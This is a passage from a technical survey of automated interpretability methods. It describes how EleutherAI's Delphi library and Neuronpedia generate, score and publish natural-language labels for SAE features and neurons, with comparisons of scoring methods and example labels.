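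The most direct replacement doesn't use exemplars. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fed a feature's direction straight into the explainer as if it were a token, and trained the explainer to output the feature's label. It can then label a new feature without anyone first searching a large body of text for excerpts. They trained it on SAE features with existing Neuronpedia labels, and scored the results with a new simulator built by the 2024 method. According to its Transluce model card, the simulator has the same task as before, which is to predict an activation for each token of a text, given a label. On features that the explainer hadn't seen in training, its labels had an average simulation score of 0.45, compared with 0.43 for the Neuronpedia labels and 0.34 for a simple baseline that copied the label of the most similar training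 feature.

Li and colleagues worked with directions in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. In early experiments with directions from other parts of the model, the explainers struggled to learn the labels. The method therefore isn't yet a ready substitute for exemplars when labelling MLP neurons, the units in Transluce's database.

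## EleutherAI's open library for labelling and scoring features

The non-profit research group EleutherAI published sae-auto-interp, a library for labelling SAE features, three months before Transluce released its neuron labels. The group later renamed the library Delphi. Caden Juang wrote most of the code, Gonçalo Paulo ran the labelling and scoring experiments, and Nora Belrose supervised. Paulo and colleagues described the library in a paper in October 2024 and presented the work in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The first experiments used SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. Those in the paper used SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, and Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose neurons Transluce labelled.

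Transluce made scoring affordable by training a small simulator. EleutherAI prompted ordinary open models without training a new one, and gave the scorer easier questions than OpenAI used, which made scoring at least five times cheaper.

### From ten million tokens to a label

Delphi first runs the subject model and the SAE over a large sample of text and stores every non-zero activation with its position. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public collection of training text, split into sequences of 256 tokens.

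Even a sample of this size misses some features. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, trained on Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of a layer's features never activated, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. This was partly because the stretches of text were short. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% of the features never activated. The share was 1%, even with the short stretches, on a sample of the Pile, another public collection that is closer to the SAE's training data. A feature may therefore lack a label because the sample never activated it.

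For each remaining feature, the explainer receives 40 exemplars of 32 tokens each. Each exemplar appears as continuous text with double angle brackets around the active tokens, followed by a list of those tokens and their activations. The format combines the readable text of Transluce's prompts with the activation values that Transluce left out. Removing the values made little difference, lowering the median scores by at most 0.01. One worked example in the prompt has brackets around the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and gives a label about common idioms with a positive tone. The instructions ask for a short description of the pattern and forbid lists of possible answers.

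The explainer in the main experiments was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, compressed to four bits per parameter to save memory. In one typical label, it described exemplars including "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat" as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return or reversal. The mention of return or reversal captures what the exemplars share, but the rest of the label is broad enough to fit a lot of text that has nothing to do with returning.

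The explainer receives 32-token exemplars, which are too short to show that a feature depends on text a page earlier. Paulo and colleagues expected the pipeline to describe such features badly. They left these features for later work because longer exemplars would mean either showing fewer exemplars or paying for a stronger explainer.

### A label as a yes-or-no test

OpenAI's simulator has to predict how active a neuron is at every token. Paulo and colleagues use a simpler test that treats a label as a binary classifier, which should separate text that activates the feature from text that doesn't.

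Their reason is the sparsity of SAE features. Most are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so knowing when a feature is active at all should be most of what there is to know. One can check this with a little algebra. Suppose a feature is active at a fraction *p* of tokens, and that its activations there have mean μ and standard deviation σ. A predictor that gives μ whenever the feature is active and 0 everywhere else accounts for the following share of the variance:

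share = (1 − p)μ² / [(1 − p)μ² + σ²]

For a rare feature, *p* is close to zero and the share of variance that the yes-or-no predictor accounts for is close to μ² / (μ² + σ²). That share is 80% if σ is half of μ, but only 50% if σ equals μ. Sparsity alone is therefore not enough to support the argument, which is good for features whose non-zero activations are roughly similar in size and weaker for features whose activations vary widely.

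The binary view also separates labels that are too broad from labels that are too narrow. EleutherAI uses the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, so it has high recall but low precision. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow. Its precision is high because everything it covers activates the feature, but its recall is lower because it misses every "won't stop".

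Scoring will reveal these faults only if the excerpts expose them. A hypothetical test might use ten excerpts that activate the feature, five of each kind, and ten that don't. Non-activating excerpts drawn from random text probably won't contain the word "stop", but ones chosen to be difficult might all contain phrases such as "bus stop".

| Label | Accuracy with random text | Accuracy with "bus stop" and the like |
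|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% |
| "the word stop" (too broad) | 100% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 75% | 75% |

The broad label looks perfect when tested on random text, while the narrow one loses points in either test. Most of EleutherAI's reported scores use random text, so they catch overly narrow labels better than overly broad ones.

EleutherAI tried two ways of making the test harder in 2024. In neighbour scoring, the non-activating excerpts come from the ten features whose directions are most similar to the feature's. The scorer's accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance. This fall probably exaggerates the problem, because similar features are often active on the same text, and the team hadn't removed excerpts that activated both. In generation scoring, a model reads the label and writes ten texts that should activate the feature.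 Many labels led to texts that didn't, possibly because of a poor label or a mistake by the model writing the texts. This test can also miss what a label leaves out, since a model could write ten sentences with "don't stop" without revealing that the label misses "won't stop".

### Detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding

Delphi's simplest score is detection. The scorer reads the label and five shuffled excerpts, then marks each excerpt 1 if it expects the feature to be active anywhere in it and 0 if not. One worked example in the prompt has a label about the tight end, a position in American football. The right answer is 1 for a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and 0 for one about a defensive end. Because the answers are short, the scorer can cover many excerpts, including weakly activating ones. In the paper's main tests, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating excerpts,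 ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 100 non-activating ones.

Detection doesn't test whether a label picks out the right token, because the scorer only judges whole excerpts. Fuzzing tests this by marking tokens in every excerpt and asking the scorer whether the marks fit the label. With the same football label, marks around "tight end" are right, and marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence on coaches are wrong. In EleutherAI's 2024 version, all the excerpts activated the feature. Five out of seven had marks on the active tokens, and the other two had marks on randomly chosen inactive tokens, with the same number marked on average.

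Fuzzing has the opposite weakness. A label that names the right kind of token but not the right context can score well, especially if the tokens are common. The label for one Gemma feature describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scores 0.90 on fuzzing because the marked tokens are phrases like "is needed", which fit the description. It scores 0.43 on detection, below chance, because such verbs are very common and the label doesn't specify which sentences activate the feature.

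Wrong marks can also be too easy to spot. Another feature is active on parts of web addresses that contain query parameters, and its label scores 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The simulator has to predict which parts of the address are active, while the fuzzing scorer mostly has to tell marks on a link from marks on ordinary text. Yet in the 2024 experiments the scorer often failed to reject wrongly marked excerpts, which the team found worrying because the marks were random. Later work has raised further doubts about such scores. Chen used Delphi's code to study shortcuts in the scoring data, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the pipeline.

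Surprisal scoring doesn't ask the scorer a question. It uses a base model, one trained only to continue text, and measures how much the label helps it to predict an excerpt. For a label *z* and an excerpt *x*, the information value is

v(x) = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

Here p(x | z) is the probability that the model assigns to the excerpt given the label, and z₀ is a stand-in label, "Various unrelated sentences". Suppose an activating excerpt has a log-probability of −70 with the real label and −74 with the stand-in. Its value is the difference, 4. If a non-activating excerpt has log-probabilities of −82 and −81, its value is −1, so the pair is ranked correctly. The surprisal score is the AUROC, the share of all such pairs in which the activating excerpt has the higher value, and it is about 0.5 for a useless label.

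Surprisal scoring has a weakness in that the model has to use a short description to better predict particular words. The method also sums log-probabilities over every token in the excerpt, so a label that concerns only one token may barely change the total. Paulo and colleagues found that surprisal agreed least with the other scores and thought their set-up could be improved.

Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. A model with 400 million parameters converts the label and each excerpt into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The score is again an AUROC, based on the cosine similarity between the label's embedding and each excerpt's. Embedding scoring is the fastest of the scoring methods, and a larger embedding model with 7 billion parameters gave similar results.

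An embedding mainly captures what an excerpt is about, so embedding scoring does badly with features that respond to small grammatical words. One feature is active on "plus", both in a sentence about installation costs and in one about potato bread. Its label, which describes conjunctions and words that add information, scores 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding. Another label, about words of direction, movement or progression, scores 0.74 on embedding because most of the activating excerpts mention movement, but 0.04 on simulation because the simulator predicts activation on the wrong words. In one passage it predicted activation on "waited" and missed "to close down", where the feature was active.

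### How the scores compare with people's ratings

Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 labels against 700 excerpts, with at least five excerpts per label. The raters chose among four options, ranging from "not related to the text" to a full description of the active tokens. The team then computed the Spearman correlation between the average ratings and each score, which measures how similar the two rankings of the labels are. The table also gives each score's correlation with simulation, from a separate set of 800 labels.

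| Score | Correlation with people | Correlation with simulation | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 | Whether the label gives the right context |
| Simulation | 0.60 | – | Labels that are too broad |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.44 | Whether the label gives the right token |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.15 | Patterns that barely help to predict the text |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.28 | Patterns unrelated to the topic |

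With only 81 labels, fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be partly chance. The gap between these three methods and the other two is much larger. Fuzzing and detection therefore seem to agree with people about as well as simulation, which takes more compute.

However, the rating task may favour fuzzing, because raters judged whether the label described the marked tokens, which is close to what a fuzzing scorer does. The task is also a poor test of precision. A rater shown "don't stop" with "stop" marked could reasonably give the label "the word stop" the top score.

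The correlations between the scores suggest two groups. Fuzzing and simulation depend on finding the right tokens, while surprisal and embedding, which correlate at 0.79, depend more on recognising the right kind of text. Detection falls between the groups, correlating at over 0.6 with surprisal and over 0.7 with both embedding and fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, since a label that does well on fuzzing and badly on detection has a fault that can't be identified from either score alone. They see embedding as a quick first filter for finding labels that need more work.

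### Choosing the exemplars

OpenAI gave its explainer only the five excerpts with the highest activations. Paulo and colleagues compared this approach on more than 500 features with sampling excerpts at random from all activating text and with sampling an equal number from each part of the activation range. The scores below are medians.

| Source of exemplars | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
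| Highest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating text | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Labels written from the highest activations were more specific than labels written from the whole range. They were better at rejecting text that doesn't activate the feature but missed more of its weaker activations. For example, given the top exemplars of a feature in layer 8 of Gemma, the explainer wrote a label about buffers that separate or protect things. Given exemplars from the whole range, it added cushions and zones, as well as "buff" and the television character Buffy. The narrow label scored 0.74 on detection and the wider one 0.93.

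For another feature, in layer 32, the wider sample made the label worse. The top exemplars produced a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Exemplars from the whole range produced a vague label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. The explainer missed the pattern because the sample included excerpts that activated the feature more weakly.

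The wider sample raises scores by only a few hundredths on average, and embedding scores favour the top exemplars. The choice of test also contributes to the result, because Paulo and colleagues drew the scoring excerpts evenly from the whole range, and labels should score higher when the exemplars and the test come from the same distribution, as EleutherAI noted in 2024. This may explain why OpenAI found the opposite, that weaker excerpts lowered its scores, since its usual test gave much more weight to the highest activations.

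Showing the explainer more exemplars helped up to a point. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 with 10 exemplars, 0.74 with 20, 0.76 with 40 and 0.75 with 60. Chain-of-thought prompting kept the fuzzing median at 0.76, lowered the embedding median from 0.68 to 0.65 and made the explainer much slower, so the team left it out of the main runs. In the 2024 tests, the explainer had tended to over-analyse and focus on irrelevant details when prompted this way, which made its labels vague. Transluce also found that step-by-step reasoning didn't help.

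### SAE features against neurons

The library also lets researchers compare features directly with neurons. Most neurons are active to some degree at every token, so a yes-or-no test doesn't suit them. Paulo and colleagues therefore made them sparse by counting a neuron as active at a token only if it was among the 32 or the 256 most active there.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
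| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Features with randomly assigned labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Features scored much higher than neurons in both models, and a larger dictionary scored higher than a smaller one in Gemma. The neurons scored slightly lower still with the looser limit of 256. Llama's neurons scored barely above random labels.

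Transluce's much better results for neurons in the same model don't necessarily contradict this. Its pipeline labelled positive and negative activations separately, chose from 25 candidate labels and tested them mostly on extreme activations. Delphi generated one label and tested it across the whole range of activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found neurons less coherent than sparse features across that range. The comparison is fair evidence that features are easier than neurons to describe over all their activations, but weaker evidence about a neuron's strongest activations, which a good label may still describe.

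### Output features and intervention scoring

Some features have no clear pattern in the text that activates them. For example, the label for feature 157 in one layer-32 SAE for Gemma 2 9B scores only 0.6 on detection, but when researchers strengthen the feature, the model produces words associated with reputation. Paulo and colleagues call this an output feature, meaning one whose effect on the model's output is easy to describe.

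One could also describe the "reputation" feature by its inputs, as active wherever a word about reputation is likely to come next. But to use this label, a scorer would have to predict what Gemma will write next, which means approximating much of Gemma's own computation. Paulo and colleagues expect this to become harder as subject models grow more capable, while the feature's effect on the output may remain simple. They also argue that someone who wants to change a model's behaviour through a feature needs to know what the feature causes, which a label based on correlations with the input doesn't establish.

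EleutherAI had met the problem in 2024, in a circuit from a model that guesses people's professions from their biographies. One feature was active on a jumble of function words and punctuation marks, and the explainer found no pattern. The team then gave it the feature's logit weights, which estimate how much the feature promotes each possible next token:

logit weights = W_U · d

Here *d* is the feature's direction and W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final list of numbers into next-token scores. The highest weights belonged to "her", "she", "herself" and similar words, and the explainer corrected its label. Detection and fuzzing couldn't give the corrected label a higher score, though, because both test only where a feature is active.

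Intervention scoring tests the effect instead. For each feature, the team collected 40 prompts that activate it and cut each one off at the first active token. The explainer saw ten of these prompts, with a list of the next tokens whose probability rose most when the researchers strengthened the feature, and wrote a label such as "numbers". For the other 30 prompts, the subject model wrote up to eight more tokens twice, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. The score measures how much easier it is to guess the label from the altered text:

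S = E_x [ E_i log p(z | i) − E_g log p(z | g) ]

Here *x* is a prompt, *g* is a normal continuation, *i* is a continuation with the feature strengthened, and *z* is the label. The scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, reads a passage followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". The probability it gives to the label as the next words is p(z | i) for the strengthened continuation and p(z | g) for the normal one. If strengthening a feature makes the model write about reputation, the label "reputation" is more probable after *i* than after *g*, and S is positive.

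A strong enough push can force a model to repeat one word whatever the prompt, and such an effect is trivially easy to label. The team therefore compared features only at equal strength, which they defined as

strength = E_x [ KL( p(· | x) ‖ p_I(· | x) ) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the model's next-token probabilities without the intervention (p) and with it (p_I). The team adjusted the strength of the intervention for each feature until the average divergence was within about 10% of a target.

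In layer 32, real features with their own labels scored higher than both random directions and real features with shuffled labels. Fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation there, so features that were hard to describe by their inputs were, on average, a little easier to describe by their effects. This fits the idea that some low-scoring features are output features that the usual pipeline mislabels, but it doesn't show that most of them are. The correlation was largely absent in the early layers, where intervention scores were low for nearly all features. It was also largely absent in layer 41, which the team could not clearly explain.

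Intervention scoring does not measure when a feature is active, and eight tokens are too few to show an effect that takes a paragraph to develop. A complete description of a feature may need one label for its inputs and another for its effects. *From Input to Output* (2026) uses an AI agent to write and test the two labels separately. On 100 features, the agent's labels for effects scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for an earlier method that labels a feature by the tokens whose probabilities it changes.

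Delphi's standard explainer still sees only the text that activates a feature. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked its labels for the first 50 features of an SAE for a smaller Gemma model. They judged that seven of these labels described the features' inputs even though the features were really output features.

### Scoring features without labels

A low value on any of these scores, as on OpenAI's, may mean that the feature has no clear meaning or that the explainer described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, remove the second possibility by scoring features without labels. They also argue that a feature can count as interpretable without a short description, as long as a person can learn from examples to recognise when it is active.

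Their main method is intruder detection, adapted from a test researchers had used for word lists. The evaluator sees five 32-token excerpts. Four activate the feature at about the same strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Every excerpt has some tokens marked, and in the intruder these are chosen at random. The evaluator tries to identify the intruder, and the feature's score is the share of correct picks, which would average 20% with random guessing.

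Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, a very small open model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the excerpts came from the highest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features correlated with theirs at 0.84 (Pearson) and 0.85 (Spearman). The people usually scored higher than the models, which suggests that the models weren't relying on patterns that people can't see. This high agreement is encouraging, but it comes from only one subject model and from evaluators who designed the test. The people and the model also did the same task, unlike in the earlier comparison with human ratings.

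A variation of this task bears on whether a label should be a yes-or-no test. All five excerpts activate the feature, but one does so at a different strength. If features were either on or off and had one meaning each, the model could only guess which excerpt was different. Llama 3.1 70B picked correctly 51% of the time when four excerpts had the highest activations and one had the lowest. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both binary and limited to one meaning.

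The features also don't behave like simple scales from weak to strong. When four excerpts had low activations and the intruder had a high one, Llama picked correctly only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the strongly activating excerpt was the clearest example of the pattern, so the weaker ones looked more out of place. Weak activations are harder to interpret, but they are not noise, since accuracy for the features that scored highest overall stayed above 75% even in the lowest part of the range.

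Intruder scores agree better with fuzzing scores than with detection scores. For Claude's intruder scores, the correlations are 0.74 and 0.59. Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs less compute, using a 22-million-parameter model to check whether a feature's activating excerpts have similar embeddings. Its correlation with the human intruder scores was only 0.48, probably because the small model gives too little weight to the marked tokens.

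Intruder detection can identify features worth labelling, but it can't replace labels because it produces no text for a person to read or search. It also works outside language models. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied it to a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, and counted a feature as interpretable only if the evaluator found the intruder at least half the time.

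### The library today

Delphi now includes both of these label-free methods alongside the earlier scores. According to the library's package page, it works with transcoders as well as SAEs, and runs explainers and scorers on the user's own machines or through OpenRouter, a paid service that gives access to many models. The default settings remain close to the paper's, with 10 million tokens of text and a compressed Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer. The page describes scorers for detection, fuzzing, simulation, surprisal and embedding, but none for interventions. Reproducing the paper requires an older branch of the code.

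Delphi's most useful addition is a search for hard negatives, which helps address labels that are too broad. Hard negatives are excerpts that resemble the activating ones in meaning but don't activate the feature. For the "stop" feature, these might include sentences in which someone does stop. According to the copy of the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, a new "contrastive" explainer is also given up to five hard negatives with up to 15 activating excerpts, so it can rule out a broad label before writing it. OpenAI's revision step had the same purpose, but GPT-4 had to invent the counterexamples, whereas Delphi finds them in text it has already processed. The search is optional, so two sets of Delphi scores may come from tests of quite different difficulty.

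## Neuronpedia's public feature labels

The Neuronpedia website has a page for every neuron or feature, with any labels, excerpts that activate it and tools for testing it. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site in 2023. One of its labelling prompts is adapted from OpenAI's, and its labelling server runs on EleutherAI's Delphi.

### From a game to a public database

Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site began as a reference for GPT-2 small's neurons, with data and code from OpenAI and more data from the researcher Neel Nanda. It soon became a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players read the text that activated a neuron most, wrote labels for the neuron and voted on each other's labels. They submitted over 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

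Lin told a commenter on the Manifund fundraising page *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* that the scores came from running OpenAI's simulator on each neuron's top known excerpts. This test favours broad labels, so the players' lead is weak evidence that their labels were precise. The site also didn't rescore old labels when someone found a text that activated the neuron more strongly. Lin had hoped to use the scored labels to fine-tune a better explainer, and Transluce did roughly this a year later with labels from GPT-4o-mini.

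Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question. Joseph Bloom, who had trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, helped him turn the site into a tool for researchers. By March 2024 the site had more than 600,000 pages for SAE features. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote labels for Bloom's features using OpenAI's method. In *Announcing Neuronpedia*, Lin and Bloom (2024) admitted that these labels were "not currently amazing".

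A year later, Lin released the site's code so that others could run private copies with their own models and features. He also released more than four terabytes of its data, covering 11 models, with over 60 million features, 50 million labels and 3 billion activations. If those round figures are right, about ten million features had no label, or more if some features had several. The dataset's listed size is now over five terabytes.

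### From an uploaded SAE to a label on a page

Most SAEs on the site come from outside researchers. According to Ecosyste.ms' *neuronpedia*, a copy of the project's documentation, a researcher first uploads the SAE to Hugging Face and adds it to the list in SAELens, an open library for training and loading SAEs. Another program, SAEDashboard, runs the subject model and the SAE on a sample of text and records where each feature is active, which takes half an hour to a few hours. The researcher then converts the results to Neuronpedia's format and contacts Lin to have them uploaded.

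The documentation's example uses 24,576 excerpts of 128 tokens from the Pile, or about 3.1 million tokens. This is less than a third of Delphi's default sample, which itself left some features inactive. Some newer samples are much larger. For one SAE on Gemma 3 27B, Neuronpedia used 238,145 excerpts of 512 tokens from chat data, or about 122 million tokens.

An explainer then writes the labels, and Neuronpedia shows two tags with each label, naming the prompt and the explainer. For example, the tags "oai_token-act-pair · gpt-4-turbo" mean GPT-4 Turbo wrote the label using the older default prompt. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* describes this prompt as OpenAI's 2023 list of tokens and activations, which Lin modified to work with newer models.

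Anyone with an account at a model provider can add another label. They choose a prompt and an explainer and supply an access key, and the page then shows the new label with their name. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) lists GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the explainers, and later copies of the explainer menu show Claude Haiku 4.5.

Neuronpedia can hold several labels for the same neuron, and they can disagree. GPT-4 Turbo's label for the first neuron of GPT-2 small describes words for personal names or locations. When a user requested a label from GPT-5 with the same prompt, it described mentions of a particular basketball player and runs of repeated numerals. The neuron may well be polysemantic, in which case both labels could be partly right.

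Users can search the labels by meaning, enter a text to find the features most active on it, or see the top features for each token of that text. A wrong label hides a feature from the label search but not from the other two, because they run the subject model and compare activations. Researchers can also download the labels and activations in bulk or request single features through an API.

Outsiders can also contribute labels along with their activations, so the tags are important for identifying a label's source. For example, EleutherAI generated its labels for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with Delphi and published them as its own dataset on Hugging Face. These are separate from the labels that Neuronpedia's prompts produced for SAEs on the same models.

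### Few signs of scores

Neuronpedia labels can have scores, but the site also shows labels without them. No published figure gives the share of labels that have scores, although the bulk exports might let someone count. The label for the Gemma 3 27B feature mentioned above is marked "No Scores", as are both labels for the first GPT-2 neuron and another neuron's GPT-4 Turbo label, which is about words containing the letters "act". These three pages are far too few to estimate a share, but they show that the site displays unscored labels as defaults.

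Cost is a likely reason. Lin and Chanin (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that labelling with a frontier model can be expensive and that scoring costs even more.

Where a score exists, its meaning depends on the method. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* gives the formula for the site's version of fuzzing, EleutherAI's test of whether a label fits the marked tokens:

score = ½ (TP / P + TN / N)

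P is the number of excerpts that activate the feature, and TP is how many of those the scorer accepts. N is the number of excerpts that don't activate it, and TN is how many of those the scorer rejects. The site uses 100 excerpts of each kind. If the scorer accepts 80 of the activating excerpts and rejects 60 of the others, the score is 0.70. A scorer that accepts everything gets 0.50, which is no better than chance.

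In May 2026, Neuronpedia added three experimental scores that use natural language autoencoders, which are pairs of models that Anthropic trained to translate activations into text and back. Lin and Chanin gave the model that writes the text, called the verbaliser, a feature's direction in place of an ordinary activation, and it sometimes wrote a passable label. This resembles Li and colleagues' approach at Transluce, except that nobody had trained the verbaliser on SAE features. Lin and Chanin said they had no idea why it worked.

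Two of the new scores compare this text with the existing label:

score = cos( e(label), e(verbaliser's text) )

Here e is a text's embedding and cos is the cosine similarity, as in EleutherAI's embedding score. One version uses the whole text, and the other uses only the last paragraph, which worked slightly better. Both measure whether two descriptions agree, so a correct label gets a low score if the verbaliser is wrong. The third score translates the label into an activation and compares it with the feature's direction. Its results were almost always very bad, which Lin and Chanin attribute to a probable conceptual error in the method.

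### The method of June 2025

In 2025, Neuronpedia's main prompt was still the adaptation of OpenAI's. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) complained that the labels were wordy, that the explainer was never given the tokens a feature promotes, and that it usually missed features best described by the next token. Lin calls these "say" features. Many would count as output features under EleutherAI's slightly different definition.

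A first attempt in May 2025 kept OpenAI's format but added the promoted tokens and asked for shorter answers. Neuronpedia's page for that prompt, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, includes labels such as "unclear", "gibberish/randomness" and "seemingly random tokens in running text". These labels give little information about the feature, but they don't describe a made-up pattern.

The June method replaced the format. According to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, it tries to replicate the way Anthropic labelled features for its own circuit graphs. It works in these steps:

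1. The pipeline takes the texts with the feature's highest activations and cuts each to 24 tokens around the peak, the token where the activation is highest.
2. It lists the peak tokens, and separately lists the token that comes immediately after each peak.
3. It adds the ten tokens that the feature's direction promotes most, which are the highest logit weights described earlier.
4. The explainer looks for a pattern in the lists, with hints and worked examples to guide it. If the tokens after the peaks share a pattern, it answers "say" followed by the pattern.
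5. The prompt forbids padding such as "tokens related to the word", and the code tidies the answer afterwards.

Some explainer models include their working in the label, which shows how they applied the procedure. One feature already had a label about the numbers 2 and 3 when a user requested another from GPT-5 mini. The new label begins with an instruction to say "number", then states that the model used method 2 because digits follow the activation peaks. A label by o3 for a different feature starts with "3", followed by an explanation that most of the promoted tokens are photography terms.

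Lin expected the method to do worse on subtle patterns that run through longer texts, because the explainer often works from lists of single tokens, but he said he had not yet found an example. Finding one would be hard without scores, because a label that misses a long-range pattern can still look plausible beside the peak tokens.

### A feature labelled "citation numbers", then "say 8"

Lin's example of a "say" feature is number 14,110 in a layer-20 transcoder for Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia shows three labels for it.

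| Prompt | Explainer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, adapted | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Bracketed citation numbers within texts |
| OpenAI's, adapted | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Citation numbers and reference identifiers in academic papers |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Say number 8 |

With the old prompt, Gemini and the more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet both described the setting in which the feature is active, and both missed the pattern in the next tokens. The new prompt listed those tokens separately. Every one was an 8, so the cheaper model could identify the pattern immediately.

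The new label is better, but the rest of the page gives reasons for caution. If the feature directly raised the probability of an 8, "8" would probably be among the promoted tokens. Those tokens are instead fragments of computer code and words in antique spelling, such as "itſelf", and Lin agrees that they are unrelated to the number. The feature could still lead to an 8 through later layers, but the only evidence for "say" is that an 8 follows in the top excerpts, which is a correlation in text rather than a measured effect on the model.

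The page also gives the feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, as 4.61%. That is about 145,000 activations in a sample of 3.1 million tokens, or one token in 22. In ordinary text, the next token is surely an 8 far less often than that. The label "Say 8" may describe the feature's strongest activations but leave most of the others unexplained.

In Lin's other main example, the promoted tokens were the useful clue. The old label on Neuronpedia for a feature in layer 21 was "a mix of location names, political words, and parts of code". The tokens it promotes most are Nairobi, London, Dublin, Sydney and six more cities, and the new label is "cities". The evidence for this label is that the feature makes the model more likely to write city names, but a reader could also take "cities" to mean that the feature is active on them.

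### Relabelling Gemma Scope and covering newer models

Both examples belong to Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs and transcoders that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma 2 models. In November 2025, Neuronpedia replaced many of the Gemma Scope labels. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* lists the relabelled SAEs and three new ones for Gemma 2 27B.

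| Subject model | Features per SAE | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 and 65,000 | 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,000 and 131,000 | 24, 26, 28, 30, 32 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 16,000 and 131,000 | 9, 20, 31 |
| Gemma 2 27B (new) | 131,000 | 10, 22, 34 |

This adds up to 29 SAEs with nearly two million features. Most layers kept their older labels, so anyone following a concept through all the layers of Gemma 2 2B will be comparing labels made by different methods.

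The new "general" prompt uses the same evidence as the June method but gives the explainer fewer instructions and examples. According to Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, the prompt relies more on the model's intelligence and suits Gemini 2.0 Flash or better. Neuronpedia designed and tested it with models that reason before they answer, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

When the prompt gives less guidance, the label depends more on the explainer model. For one feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the general prompt produced "Location followed by a dash" with Gemini 2.0 Flash and "cities and associated entities" with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The older label on Neuronpedia, from GPT-4o-mini, was "references to specific cities or locations". If the dash is part of the pattern, the other two labels are too broad.

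Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has also labelled features in Gemma Scope 2, the successor for Gemma 3. Some of its labels are precise, such as "browser developer tools". Another lists five words, from "Shakiness" to "Shakira", when describing their shared beginning would have been shorter and more general. For one feature, the published label is the explainer's reasoning, which runs to many paragraphs, repeats the instruction to answer in 3 to 20 words, and breaks off before reaching an answer. A simple length limit would have caught this, so Neuronpedia evidently published at least some labels without checking them.

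Gemma Scope 2 is larger than everything Neuronpedia hosted in March 2025. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that it has more than 64 million features across ten Gemma 3 models. The labels for some of these models were unfinished in January 2026, and the team expected to complete them by mid-February.

By late 2025, Neuronpedia also had labels for SAEs on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. In May 2026, it added labels for seven Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and for Olmo 3 32B from the non-profit Allen AI. Each of these eight models has an SAE for only one layer, near the middle, so users can look for a concept there but can't follow it through the model.

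### Checking a label before trusting a circuit graph

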